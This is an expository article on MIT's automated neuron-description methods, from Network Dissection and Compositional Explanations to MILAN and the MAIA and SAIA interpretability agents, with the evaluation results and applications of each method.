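# MILAN and MAIA: MIT's systems for describing neurons automatically

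## Background: neurons, example images and early labels

MILAN (2022) and MAIA (2024) are systems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that write short English descriptions of what single neurons in an image-recognition network respond to. They are part of interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. MILAN writes its description from the images that activate a neuron most strongly. MAIA, a language model that can also process images, runs experiments on the neuron before describing it. Both build on two older methods, Network Dissection (2017) and Compositional Explanations (2020), which labeled neurons using a fixed list of concepts.

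### Neurons, activations and exemplars

An image network passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". Most networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that each layer slides a set of small filters across the whole image. Each filter, or channel, counts as one neuron, which many papers call a "unit". The neuron outputs a number, its activation, at every position in the image. These numbers form a grid called the activation map, with high values wherever the pattern the filter responds to appears. The highest value in the map can serve as a single activation for the whole image.

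Nobody chooses what a neuron responds to. It is a by-product of training, which adjusts the filters to improve the network's final answers. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but no label for airplanes as objects, yet one neuron, unit 150, became an airplane detector. Its peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

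To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each, and keep those with the highest activations, usually 15. These images are the neuron's exemplars, and the regions of high activation are highlighted in each. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, where they give the example of a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. They concede that such regions do not completely characterize what a neuron does in the network. Exemplars also don't show which images activate the neuron moderately, because they include only the highest activations.

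### Why label every neuron, and why not by hand

An auditor who has a description of every neuron can search the descriptions for neurons that respond to, for example, faces or a spurious feature. A spurious feature is a cue, such as a background, that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. In *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an MIT CSAIL news article about MAIA, project co-lead Sarah Schwettmann calls locating behaviors inside large systems a key part of checking them for safety before deployment.

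The obstacle to describing neurons by hand is the amount of work. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that OpenAI used a language model to describe 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards. At an assumed five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,000 hours, or about twelve working years, to do the same, and would have to start again for the next model. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) observe in *FIND* that most accounts of the mechanisms inside trained networks had involved small models, narrow phenomena and a great deal of human labor.

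### Network Dissection: the best match on a list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labeling by treating each neuron as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing in a picture. They merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, in which people had marked most concepts pixel by pixel. The method tests each neuron against 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors.

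1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps.
2. Set a threshold for this neuron so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, exceed it.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations, since maps in late layers are coarse, and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. The marked pixels form the neuron's mask.
4. Measure how well the mask overlaps the annotated pixels of each concept.
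5. Label the neuron with the concept that overlaps best, and count it as a detector for that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

Here M(x) is the set of pixels in the neuron's mask for image x, L(x) is the set of pixels annotated with the concept, the bars denote the number of pixels in a set, and the sums run over the images. The numerator counts pixels in both sets and the denominator counts pixels in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1.

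Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels over the whole collection, and that three concepts are in the running.

| Concept | Annotated pixels | Shared with the mask | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1,400 | 600 | 1,800 | 0.33 |
| animal | 6,000 | 900 | 6,100 | 0.15 |
| snout | 300 | 250 | 1,050 | 0.24 |

The neuron gets the label "dog". "Animal" covers more of the mask, but it also covers thousands of pixels where the neuron is inactive. "Snout" covers only a quarter of the mask.

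Real scores are much lower than these, which is why the cutoff can be as low as 0.04. They are low partly because the mask covers only about 0.5% of positions, so a concept that covers 5% of the pixels cannot score much above 0.1 even if the neuron never fires outside it. Still, a label from Network Dissection is best read as the closest match on the list, which may not be very close.

To test the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions. They tested only neurons in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, whose meaning people had already agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early neurons respond to simple colors and textures,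 and Broden had too few of those.

To see whether single neurons are worth labelling, the researchers also tested in the same paper whether random mixtures of neurons match concepts just as well. They replaced the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them (a rotation, in mathematical terms), which together carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, so single neurons match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do. Even so, single neurons may not be the best thing to study. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure in language models is spread over many neurons at once.

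### Compositional Explanations: joining concepts with logic

One word is often not enough to describe a neuron, because a neuron may respond to dogs and also to something else, and Network Dissection reports only the better match. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the masks and the IoU score but let the label be a logical formula that joins concepts from the list with AND, OR and NOT. Each formula picks out a set of pixels, so its overlap with the neuron's mask can be computed as it is for a single concept.

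The number of possible formulas is enormous, so the method uses a shortcut called beam search. It scores all the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of those with further concepts, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. For neuron 106 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another scene classifier, the best single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17. It included pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, but excluded football fields. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. Another neuron's formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

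The average IoU across the whole layer rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was expected, because the larger set of labels includes every label in the smaller one. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things.

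Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards candidates that might have led to it. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) built a search guaranteed to find the best formula under the usual restrictions on its structure. They found that, where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the earlier labels were not the best available.

Both methods need someone to fix the vocabulary in advance, and a better search does not remove that limit. The search labeled one ResNet-18 neuron "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and concluded that the neuron detects vertical rails. Broden has no annotation for these, so the search combined labels for things that have them. A person who sees the images can work out what the formula means, but a program that searches the labels for "rails" would find nothing. The limit matters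 most in an audit, where the behavior of interest may be one that nobody thought to include in the vocabulary. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, notes that both methods also require images with pixel-level annotations and apply mainly to convolutional neurons. An outside model can now supply the annotations, which saves labor, but it still needs a list of concepts to mark.

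### Three ways to judge a description

Methods that can describe a neuron with any English phrase don't come with a single score like IoU, so researchers have to decide what makes a description good. They use three standards: agreement with human descriptions, prediction of the neuron's activation on new inputs, and causal effect inside the network.

Agreement is the easiest to measure. Researchers compare the machine's description with what people write about the same exemplars, or ask raters whether it fits. But these people see only images on which the neuron fired, so this method can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. A rater who sees only those three will accept "animal" as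 readily as "pet". Over all six pictures, "pet" has an IoU of 1 and "animal" has an IoU of 0.5.

Predictive tests deal with that problem by checking whether the neuron activates on new inputs that fit the description and not on others. Under Huang and colleagues' strict standard, the neuron should activate on all and only the inputs that fit. A description can then fail because the neuron doesn't activate on some inputs that fit, or because it activates on some that don't. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, applied a predictive test to MAIA. They generated images that a label implied should excite the neuron, along with unrelated ones, and compared the activations.

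A neuron's causal effect is how its output affects the rest of the network downstream. The basic way to measure it is ablation, which means setting the neuron's output to zero, leaving everything else alone, and seeing what changes. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found that the four neurons that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, which fell to 64.0% when they removed those four of the layer's 512 neurons. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 scene types.

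Huang and colleagues use a finer intervention for language models. To test whether a neuron represents years, for example, they start with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They then replace the neuron's value with the value it had when the prompt named a different year. If the neuron represents the year, the model should now answer with the year after that one.

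What makes a neuron fire and what the neuron does to the output are therefore separate questions, and an explanation can get one right and the other wrong. A neuron might fire reliably on snow even though later layers make little or no use of its output. Ablating a neuron may show that it matters for classifying ski resorts, but not that "snow" is the right word for it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that most neuron descriptions cover only what makes the neuron fire, and Mu and Andreas warn against reading their own descriptions as causal proof.

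Researchers can still use input-side labels to decide where to look for effects. The neuron for water that is not blue has a strong connection to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas recolored the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto", as did the answers of several other networks. But a well-fitting label is not evidence that a neuron is useful. In a text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the neurons with the best-fitting formulas tended to be active where the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60). Many of them responded to crude cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence.

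### The MIT program

The early methods and the later systems share authors. Antonio Torralba, a professor at MIT, co-wrote Network Dissection, and Jacob Andreas, also a professor there, co-wrote Compositional Explanations. MILAN brought them together with Evan Hernandez, a doctoral student, and with Schwettmann and David Bau. Tamar Rott Shaham, a postdoctoral researcher, joined for FIND and led both it and MAIA jointly with Schwettmann, who by December 2024 had moved to the interpretability startup Transluce, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, mention. Torralba, Andreas and Rott Shaham are on every paper from FIND onward:

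- MILAN (2022) replaced the fixed vocabulary with free English descriptions of a neuron's exemplars.
- FIND (2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known behavior, for testing systems that write descriptions.
- MAIA (2024) is an interpretability agent, a language model with tools that chooses experiments on another model and revises its hypothesis as results come in.
- SAIA (2025), which Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, introduced, tests its own conclusion and resumes experimenting if the conclusion fails.
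- The evaluation study of 2026, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that matching published human explanations is an unreliable test of such agents.

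## MILAN: describing a neuron from its most activating images

MILAN was the first automatic method to describe single vision neurons in free-form English instead of picking labels from a list. The name stands for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons". It is a one-pass method, meaning that it writes its description from a fixed set of exemplars, the images that activate the neuron most, and runs no further experiments. Newer methods have beaten it by wide margins.

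### From exemplars to a phrase

MILAN describes a neuron in five steps:

1. Collect the neuron's 15 exemplars.
2. Make a mask for each image as Network Dissection does, but set the threshold at the 0.99 percentile, so that the top 1% of the neuron's activations count instead of the top 0.5%.
3. Give the images and masks to a captioning model. It estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the exemplars E would describe them with the phrase d.
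4. Build phrases word by word with a beam search, which keeps the 50 most probable candidates.
5. Rerank the 50 candidates, giving a bonus to phrases that people rarely use for other neurons, and return the winner.

For the third step, Hernandez and colleagues adapted Show, Attend and Tell, an older model that captions single photographs. An image classifier first converts each exemplar into a list of numbers. These come from the classifier's early layers, which respond to colors and edges, and its late layers, which respond to objects. The mask gives the highlighted regions most of the weight. A small recurrent network then writes the phrase, recalculating before each word how much weight to give each of the 15 images.

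The bonus in the last step requires a second model, which estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase d to describe a neuron, regardless of which neuron it is. This model learns only from the text of human descriptions and receives no images.

### Why rare phrases get a bonus

People often describe images correctly but too generally. One neuron in AlexNet responds to text on screens, and the human description of its exemplars was just "text". A captioning model that imitates people will make the same choice. MILAN therefore ranks its candidates by

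score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Log probabilities are negative, so subtracting log p(d) raises the score, and more so for rarer phrases. The constant λ sets the size of this bonus. At λ = 0, the method is plain captioning. At λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the phrase and the exemplars, which measures how much more likely the phrase is for these exemplars than for neurons in general.

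The following example uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Phrase | p(d \| E) | p(d) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 0.20 | 0.05 | **−1.61** | −1.01 | 1.39 |
| text on screens | 0.12 | 0.0005 | −2.12 | **−0.60** | 5.48 |
| text screens | 0.002 | 0.000004 | −6.21 | −3.73 | **6.21** |

Plain captioning produces "text". At λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, "text on screens" scores highest. It is 100 times rarer than "text" in general but only 1.7 times less likely for these exemplars, and at this setting a phrase 100 times rarer can be up to 2.5 times less likely and still score higher. At λ = 1, the garbled "text screens" scores highest because people would hardly ever write it to describe anything. Hernandez and colleagues found in practice that the full bonus penalizes common words such as "the" and tends to produce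 broken English. The small λ and the shortlist of 50 probable phrases both guard against that.

### The training data

MILAN needs descriptions of what several image regions have in common, but existing caption collections describe whole photographs one at a time. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected their own descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS. The dataset covers about 20,000 neurons from seven models, though their project page gives the number as 17,000. AlexNet, the much deeper classifier ResNet152 and the image generator BigGAN each appear in two versions, one trained on ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and one on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. The seventh model is DINO, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network.

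For each neuron, three paid workers described the exemplars, producing about 60,000 descriptions in total. They were told to summarize everything inside the highlighted regions in one sentence. Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned eight cents for it. The descriptions averaged 4.5 words.

### Agreement with human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how closely MILAN's descriptions matched the human ones. BERTScore uses a language model to pair each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, so "car" earns some credit against "vehicle". Raw scores are high even for unrelated phrases, so researchers often rescale them to put unrelated text near 0. The MILAN figures appear to be rescaled.

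In the main comparison, the researchers trained MILAN on all but one of the annotated networks and tested it on the one left out.

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Plain captioning | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

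The two older methods were at a disadvantage here. Neither was trained on the workers' descriptions, Network Dissection ran without its texture labels, and Compositional Explanations produces logical formulas rather than phrases. Plain captioning is the fairer comparison because it uses the same captioning model as MILAN, without the bonus for rare phrases. MILAN scores .01 to .08 higher than plain captioning.

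Agreement usually falls as the training data differ more from the test network. MILAN scored .49 and .52 on the two BigGAN models when it had trained on other neurons from the same networks, but .34 when it had trained only on classifiers. It scored lowest, .27, when it trained on BigGAN and was tested on classifiers. Transfer between ImageNet and Places365 models gave .30 and .33. After training only on convolutional networks, MILAN scored .34 on the vision transformer, a smaller drop than one might expect from a change of architecture.

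These numbers look low, but the workers agreed with each other even less, averaging between .17 and .27 depending on the model. MILAN's descriptions in these generalization tests averaged 2.7 words and drew on about 1,000 different words, against some 4,600 in the human descriptions. A short, typical phrase can agree moderately well with three differently worded human descriptions, so MILAN's higher agreement does not mean that it describes neurons better than people do.

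Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of this in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 ResNet152 neurons on which at least two of the three workers roughly agreed. This uninformative label averaged .854 on the raw BERTScore scale, while MILAN scored .847 and the workers' agreement with one another was .848. Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, also scored lower than "depictions". They concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as ground truth when comparing methods.

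The original scores show only that MILAN can reproduce much of what people tend to write about exemplars, including for networks it was not trained on, and that the bonus for rare phrases helps a little. They don't test whether a description is true of the neuron, because the human descriptions are based on the same 15 images. Hernandez and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check and argue that the final test is whether the descriptions give people insights they can act on. They offer three applications.

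### Three uses

The first was a study of which neurons matter most, in which Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the neurons of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the neurons by a property of their descriptions, such as the number of adjectives, then deleted them in that order, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell faster than under random deletion when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions joined very different things, such as "animals, vehicles, and vases".

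Depth in the network may explain part of this. Neurons with adjectives in their descriptions are most common in early layers, and those with very dissimilar words are more common in late ones. Deleting neurons in an early layer affects every layer after it, and the experiment did not match the randomly deleted neurons by layer. It therefore shows that the wording of a neuron's description correlates with the neuron's importance, but not that responding to attributes makes a neuron important.

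The second use was a privacy audit. Some researchers blur the faces in training images so that models learn less about individual people. Hernandez and colleagues compared 12 models trained on a blurred version of ImageNet with counterparts trained on the ordinary version. They searched MILAN's descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and inspected every match by hand. They found 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the blurred ones. Several neurons in the blurred models seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, though not exclusively.

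Blurring evidently did not stop the models from learning to respond to faces. The exact counts are less certain, because inspection by hand can remove false matches but can't find face neurons that MILAN described in other words. Both groups may contain more face neurons than were counted.

Only the third use changed a network's behavior. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images, which made the text a spurious feature. When they wrote a random class name, usually a wrong one, on the test images, the network classified 58.8% of them correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without text.

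They then searched the descriptions of 1,024 neurons for "text", "word" or "letter", and found 300 neurons that matched. To choose which to delete, they removed each one separately, measured the effect on ordinary validation images, and started with those whose removal did the least harm. Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text. The same procedure applied to all neurons, regardless of description, raised accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions helped to find the right neurons.

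However, the researchers used the misleading test images to settle on deleting 13 neurons, and someone repairing a real model may not have such images. When the researchers used only ordinary validation images to decide when to stop, they deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points, which left most of the damage unrepaired.

### Failures and caveats

Some of MILAN's descriptions are wrong. It labeled a neuron for brass instruments "noodle dishes", and its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Other descriptions are too vague to use, such as "similar color patterns", or describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the human descriptions may be noisy and that the captioning model may behave unexpectedly on material very different from its training data. They call the descriptions partial and present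 MILAN as a supplement to expert review and formal verification, not a replacement for them.

Vague descriptions are a particular problem for audits, which depend on searching for the right word. Bai and colleagues ran a similar search. For each class in several other image collections, they picked the ImageNet neuron whose description was closest to the class name and measured how well it detected that class. Neurons chosen using MILAN's descriptions scored .59 to .65, and those chosen using Describe-and-Dissect's scored .70 to .74. Guessing would score .5.

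### How MILAN ranks now

Four later evaluations tested MILAN on the same network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. All four also tested CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced soon after MILAN. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a large model that matches images to text, to choose a neuron's label from a list, typically the 20,000 most common English words.

| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Best method in the test |
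|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the true class name | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 (CLIP-Dissect) |
| Mean human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 (Describe-and-Dissect) |
| Separating generated images from others (AUC) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 (INVERT) |
| Correlation with activations on all images | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.24 (Linear Explanations) |

The first row shows Oikarinen and Weng's own test, which used neurons in the network's last layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the right label is known. In the second row, Bai and colleagues showed raters the ten most activating images for each neuron along with descriptions from four methods. Raters picked MILAN's description as the best 13% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

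The third row comes from *CoSy*, a benchmark that turns each description into pictures with an image generator and feeds them to the network. Its AUC is the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary image does, so a meaningless description would score 0.5. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65 on the six networks in the benchmark. Its scores were low partly because of descriptions such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw.

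The last row comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used an image-and-text model to judge how well each image in a large collection fitted the description. It then correlated those judgments with the neuron's activations, which tests the description over the whole range of activations, not only the highest ones. MILAN came last of eight methods on ResNet-50 and also on a vision transformer, where it scored 0.02. The transformer result is less informative because MILAN expects a map of activations and these neurons give only a single number. The paper's study with human raters included only the five best methods, so it left out MILAN.

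All four tests come from groups with a competing method. Oikarinen and Weng also worked on Describe-and-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and *CoSy* shares authors with INVERT. Some design choices in the tests worked against MILAN. For instance, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably have done better if they had selected images by peak rather than average activation. But the four measures are quite different, and MILAN does badly on all of them, even on a network much like the ones it trained on. It seems safe to conclude that its descriptions are well below the current standard.

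By 2026, some comparisons no longer included MILAN. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) discusses it only as earlier work. In the LINE method, a language model proposes a concept, the concept is tested on generated images, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95 on the *CoSy* measures, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE and *CoSy* use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage, but LINE stayed ahead when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave it a different generator.

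MILAN probably fell behind mainly because its captions were worse, not because it relied on a neuron's most activating images. Describe-and-Dissect starts from the same kind of images but captions them with large pretrained models, whereas MILAN's captioning model was trained on 60,000 short crowd-written descriptions. Describe-and-Dissect then tests its candidate phrases on generated images. When Bai and colleagues removed that step, the average rating in a separate test fell only from 3.97 to 3.84, so the step seems to account for little of the method's advantage over MILAN.

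## MAIA and SAIA: agents that run experiments

MAIA can test a guess about a neuron before describing it, whereas MILAN can only describe what its 15 exemplars show. MAIA consists of GPT-4V, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, and a set of tools for experimenting on the model being studied. Nobody trained it to describe neurons. Its descriptions predict neurons' activations better than MILAN's, but on two of the three networks in the main test they do no better than those CLIP-Dissect produces without experiments. MAIA also tends to stop experimenting too early. SAIA, the same group's 2025 agent, has to check its conclusion against new images before it can finish.

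### How MAIA works

MAIA starts with two pieces of text: the documentation for a small library of Python functions, and a question such as "describe the behavior of unit 487 in layer 4 of CLIP". One part of the library gives access to the subject model. MAIA passes images to it and gets back the neuron's activation on each, along with a copy of the image in which the most active region is highlighted. The other part holds the tools:

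- **Exemplars.** This tool finds the neuron's exemplars in ImageNet. MAIA often begins here.
- **Image generation.** Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, makes new images from prompts that MAIA writes.
- **Image editing.** A second model, InstructPix2Pix, changes an image according to an instruction such as "replace the dog with a lion".
- **Description by a fresh model.** Another instance of GPT-4V describes the highlighted regions, or summarizes what several images have in common. It doesn't know MAIA's current hypotheses, so they can't bias it.
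- **Experiment log.** MAIA saves results here for use in later rounds.

In each round, MAIA writes a short program that combines some of these tools. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns the activations and images. MAIA then revises its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. Its instructions are to test both general and specific hypotheses, and to continue until it has confirmed or rejected all of them. It finishes with a short label and a longer description. If the neuron responds to unrelated things, MAIA should list them all, joined by OR.

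MIT CSAIL describes a MAIA run on a neuron whose exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties, and tested each idea separately by generating and editing images. When it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, the activation rose. The face was already in the picture, so the increase points to neckwear. The exemplars alone could not have settled this, because ties, chins and necks appeared in them together.

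Editing also produces images that rarely appear in photograph collections. Rott Shaham and colleagues give the example of a horse with antelope horns, which separates the effect of the horns from that of the antelope.

### Predicting activations on new images

In the main test, MAIA described 100 neurons in each of three networks: the classifier ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO, and the image half of CLIP, in a version built on ResNet-50. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the same neurons using MAIA's tools. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones. The predictive test then had four steps:

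1. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should excite the neuron and seven for unrelated images.
2. The prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the experts go into one pool of 42.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 reads one description at a time and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. An image generator turns the chosen prompts into pictures, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation on them.

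Pooling the prompts exposes incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, the second GPT-4 may classify a dog picture as unrelated, and the neuron will fire on it. But a concept that every method missed never enters the pool. The test can therefore rank descriptions but can't show that the best one is complete.

The table shows the average activation on images that fit the description. Activations have no common scale across networks, so only values in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

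| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks and roughly matches the experts on two. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect is large only on DINO. On the other two networks, CLIP-Dissect's descriptions drew lower activations from the unrelated images than MAIA's did. Subtracting those activations puts CLIP-Dissect slightly ahead of MAIA, by 2.23 to 2.17 on ResNet-152 and by 1.81 to 1.66 on CLIP. MAIA's advantage over MILAN on these networks is weak evidence that running experiments improves descriptions, because CLIP-Dissect runs none and has the same advantage.

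Most of the gain over MILAN comes from later layers, as the figures for ResNet-152 show.

| Layers of ResNet-152 | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 | 7.23 | 7.28 | 7.83 |
| Block 1 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Block 2 | 20 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Block 3 | 25 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 2.59 |
| Block 4 | 30 | 5.41 | 7.10 | 7.89 |

In CLIP, MAIA scores 4.90 and MILAN 3.56 in the last block, but MAIA leads by no more than 0.24 in earlier blocks. In DINO, the big difference is in layer 9, where MAIA scores 6.31 and MILAN 3.50. The two are close again in layer 11.

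In some early layers, none of the descriptions predicted neurons' activations well. In block 1 of ResNet-152, the average activation was 0.78 for images that fitted MAIA's descriptions and 0.69 for unrelated images. With the experts' descriptions, unrelated images had the higher average, 0.64 compared with 0.46 for images that fitted. The simple colors and textures that activate early neurons occur in almost any picture, so a text prompt is probably a poor way to turn these neurons on or off.

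A second test used real photographs and human participants, so it did not depend on GPT-4 or an image generator. Participants read a description and chose which of four sets of ImageNet images activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would give 25%. With MAIA's descriptions, they chose correctly 78.5% of the time for ResNet-152, 65.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for DINO. With MILAN's descriptions, the figures were 66.0%, 57.2% and 48.0%, and with the experts' they were 85.5%, 69.6% and 81.2%. MAIA's descriptions again did better than MILAN's, but this time the experts' did best on every network, by a wide margin on DINO.

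### Neurons with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic ones. Each combines two existing models, one that finds objects matching a text phrase and one that outlines them. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

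Crowd workers saw the true label and two descriptions, and picked the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' description to MILAN's in 83%. The comparisons with experts cover only the quarter of the neurons that the experts described, so the 83% and the 73% come from different sets of neurons.

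These neurons are probably easier to describe than real ones. Their concepts all have short English names, and the researchers kept only concepts the detector could find reliably. Some real neurons respond to edges, or to a wheel-and-spoke pattern that flowers and bicycle tires share, and the detector can't imitate those. The result shows that MAIA can usually find a nameable concept when there is one.

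### Which tools matter

Rott Shaham and colleagues removed tools from MAIA to see which ones it needs. They report that it did worse with only exemplars or only generated images than with both, and that it did better when DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, replaced Stable Diffusion. The numbers below are average activations on images that fit the description, for the neurons that the experts also described.

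| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

The paper labels these columns only by the source of the images. It does not make clear whether MAIA also had exemplars in the last two, so readers can't tell from the figures how much exemplars add to generated images. The benefit of generated images varies. With Stable Diffusion, the gain over exemplars alone is large on CLIP and close to zero on ResNet-152.

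Using DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's score on two networks and slightly lowered it on DINO. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of MAIA's tools limits it more than its ability to use them does. That may be right, but the predictive test also used DALL-E 3 to make its pictures, which could favor a version of MAIA that had experimented on pictures from the same generator.

### Removing a spurious feature

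MAIA's most practical test was to repair a classifier that relied on backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a dataset of generated images of four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed usually appears against a particular background, such as snow or a beach. The pairings are different in the test images.

The researchers first used ℓ1 regularization to select the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the final layer. This method penalizes a classifier for the weights it uses, so most weights drop to zero, and the researchers kept the neurons whose weights did not. MAIA then tested each of the 50, often by generating images of all four breeds in several environments, and judged whether the neuron responded to one breed regardless of the setting. It approved 22 neurons, and the researchers trained a new final classifier on only those, using images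 that still had the misleading backgrounds.

| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 512 | 0.731 |
| Statistical selection | 50 | 0.779 |
| Statistical selection | 22 | 0.757 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 0.705 |
| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | 0.690 |
| MAIA | 22 | 0.837 |
| Statistical selection, balanced images | 147 | 0.830 |
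| Statistical selection, balanced images | 22 | 0.865 |

The random and statistical controls show that not just any small set of neurons would have done as well. The methods in the last two rows used a small set of images without the misleading pairings, and MAIA came close to their results without using such images.

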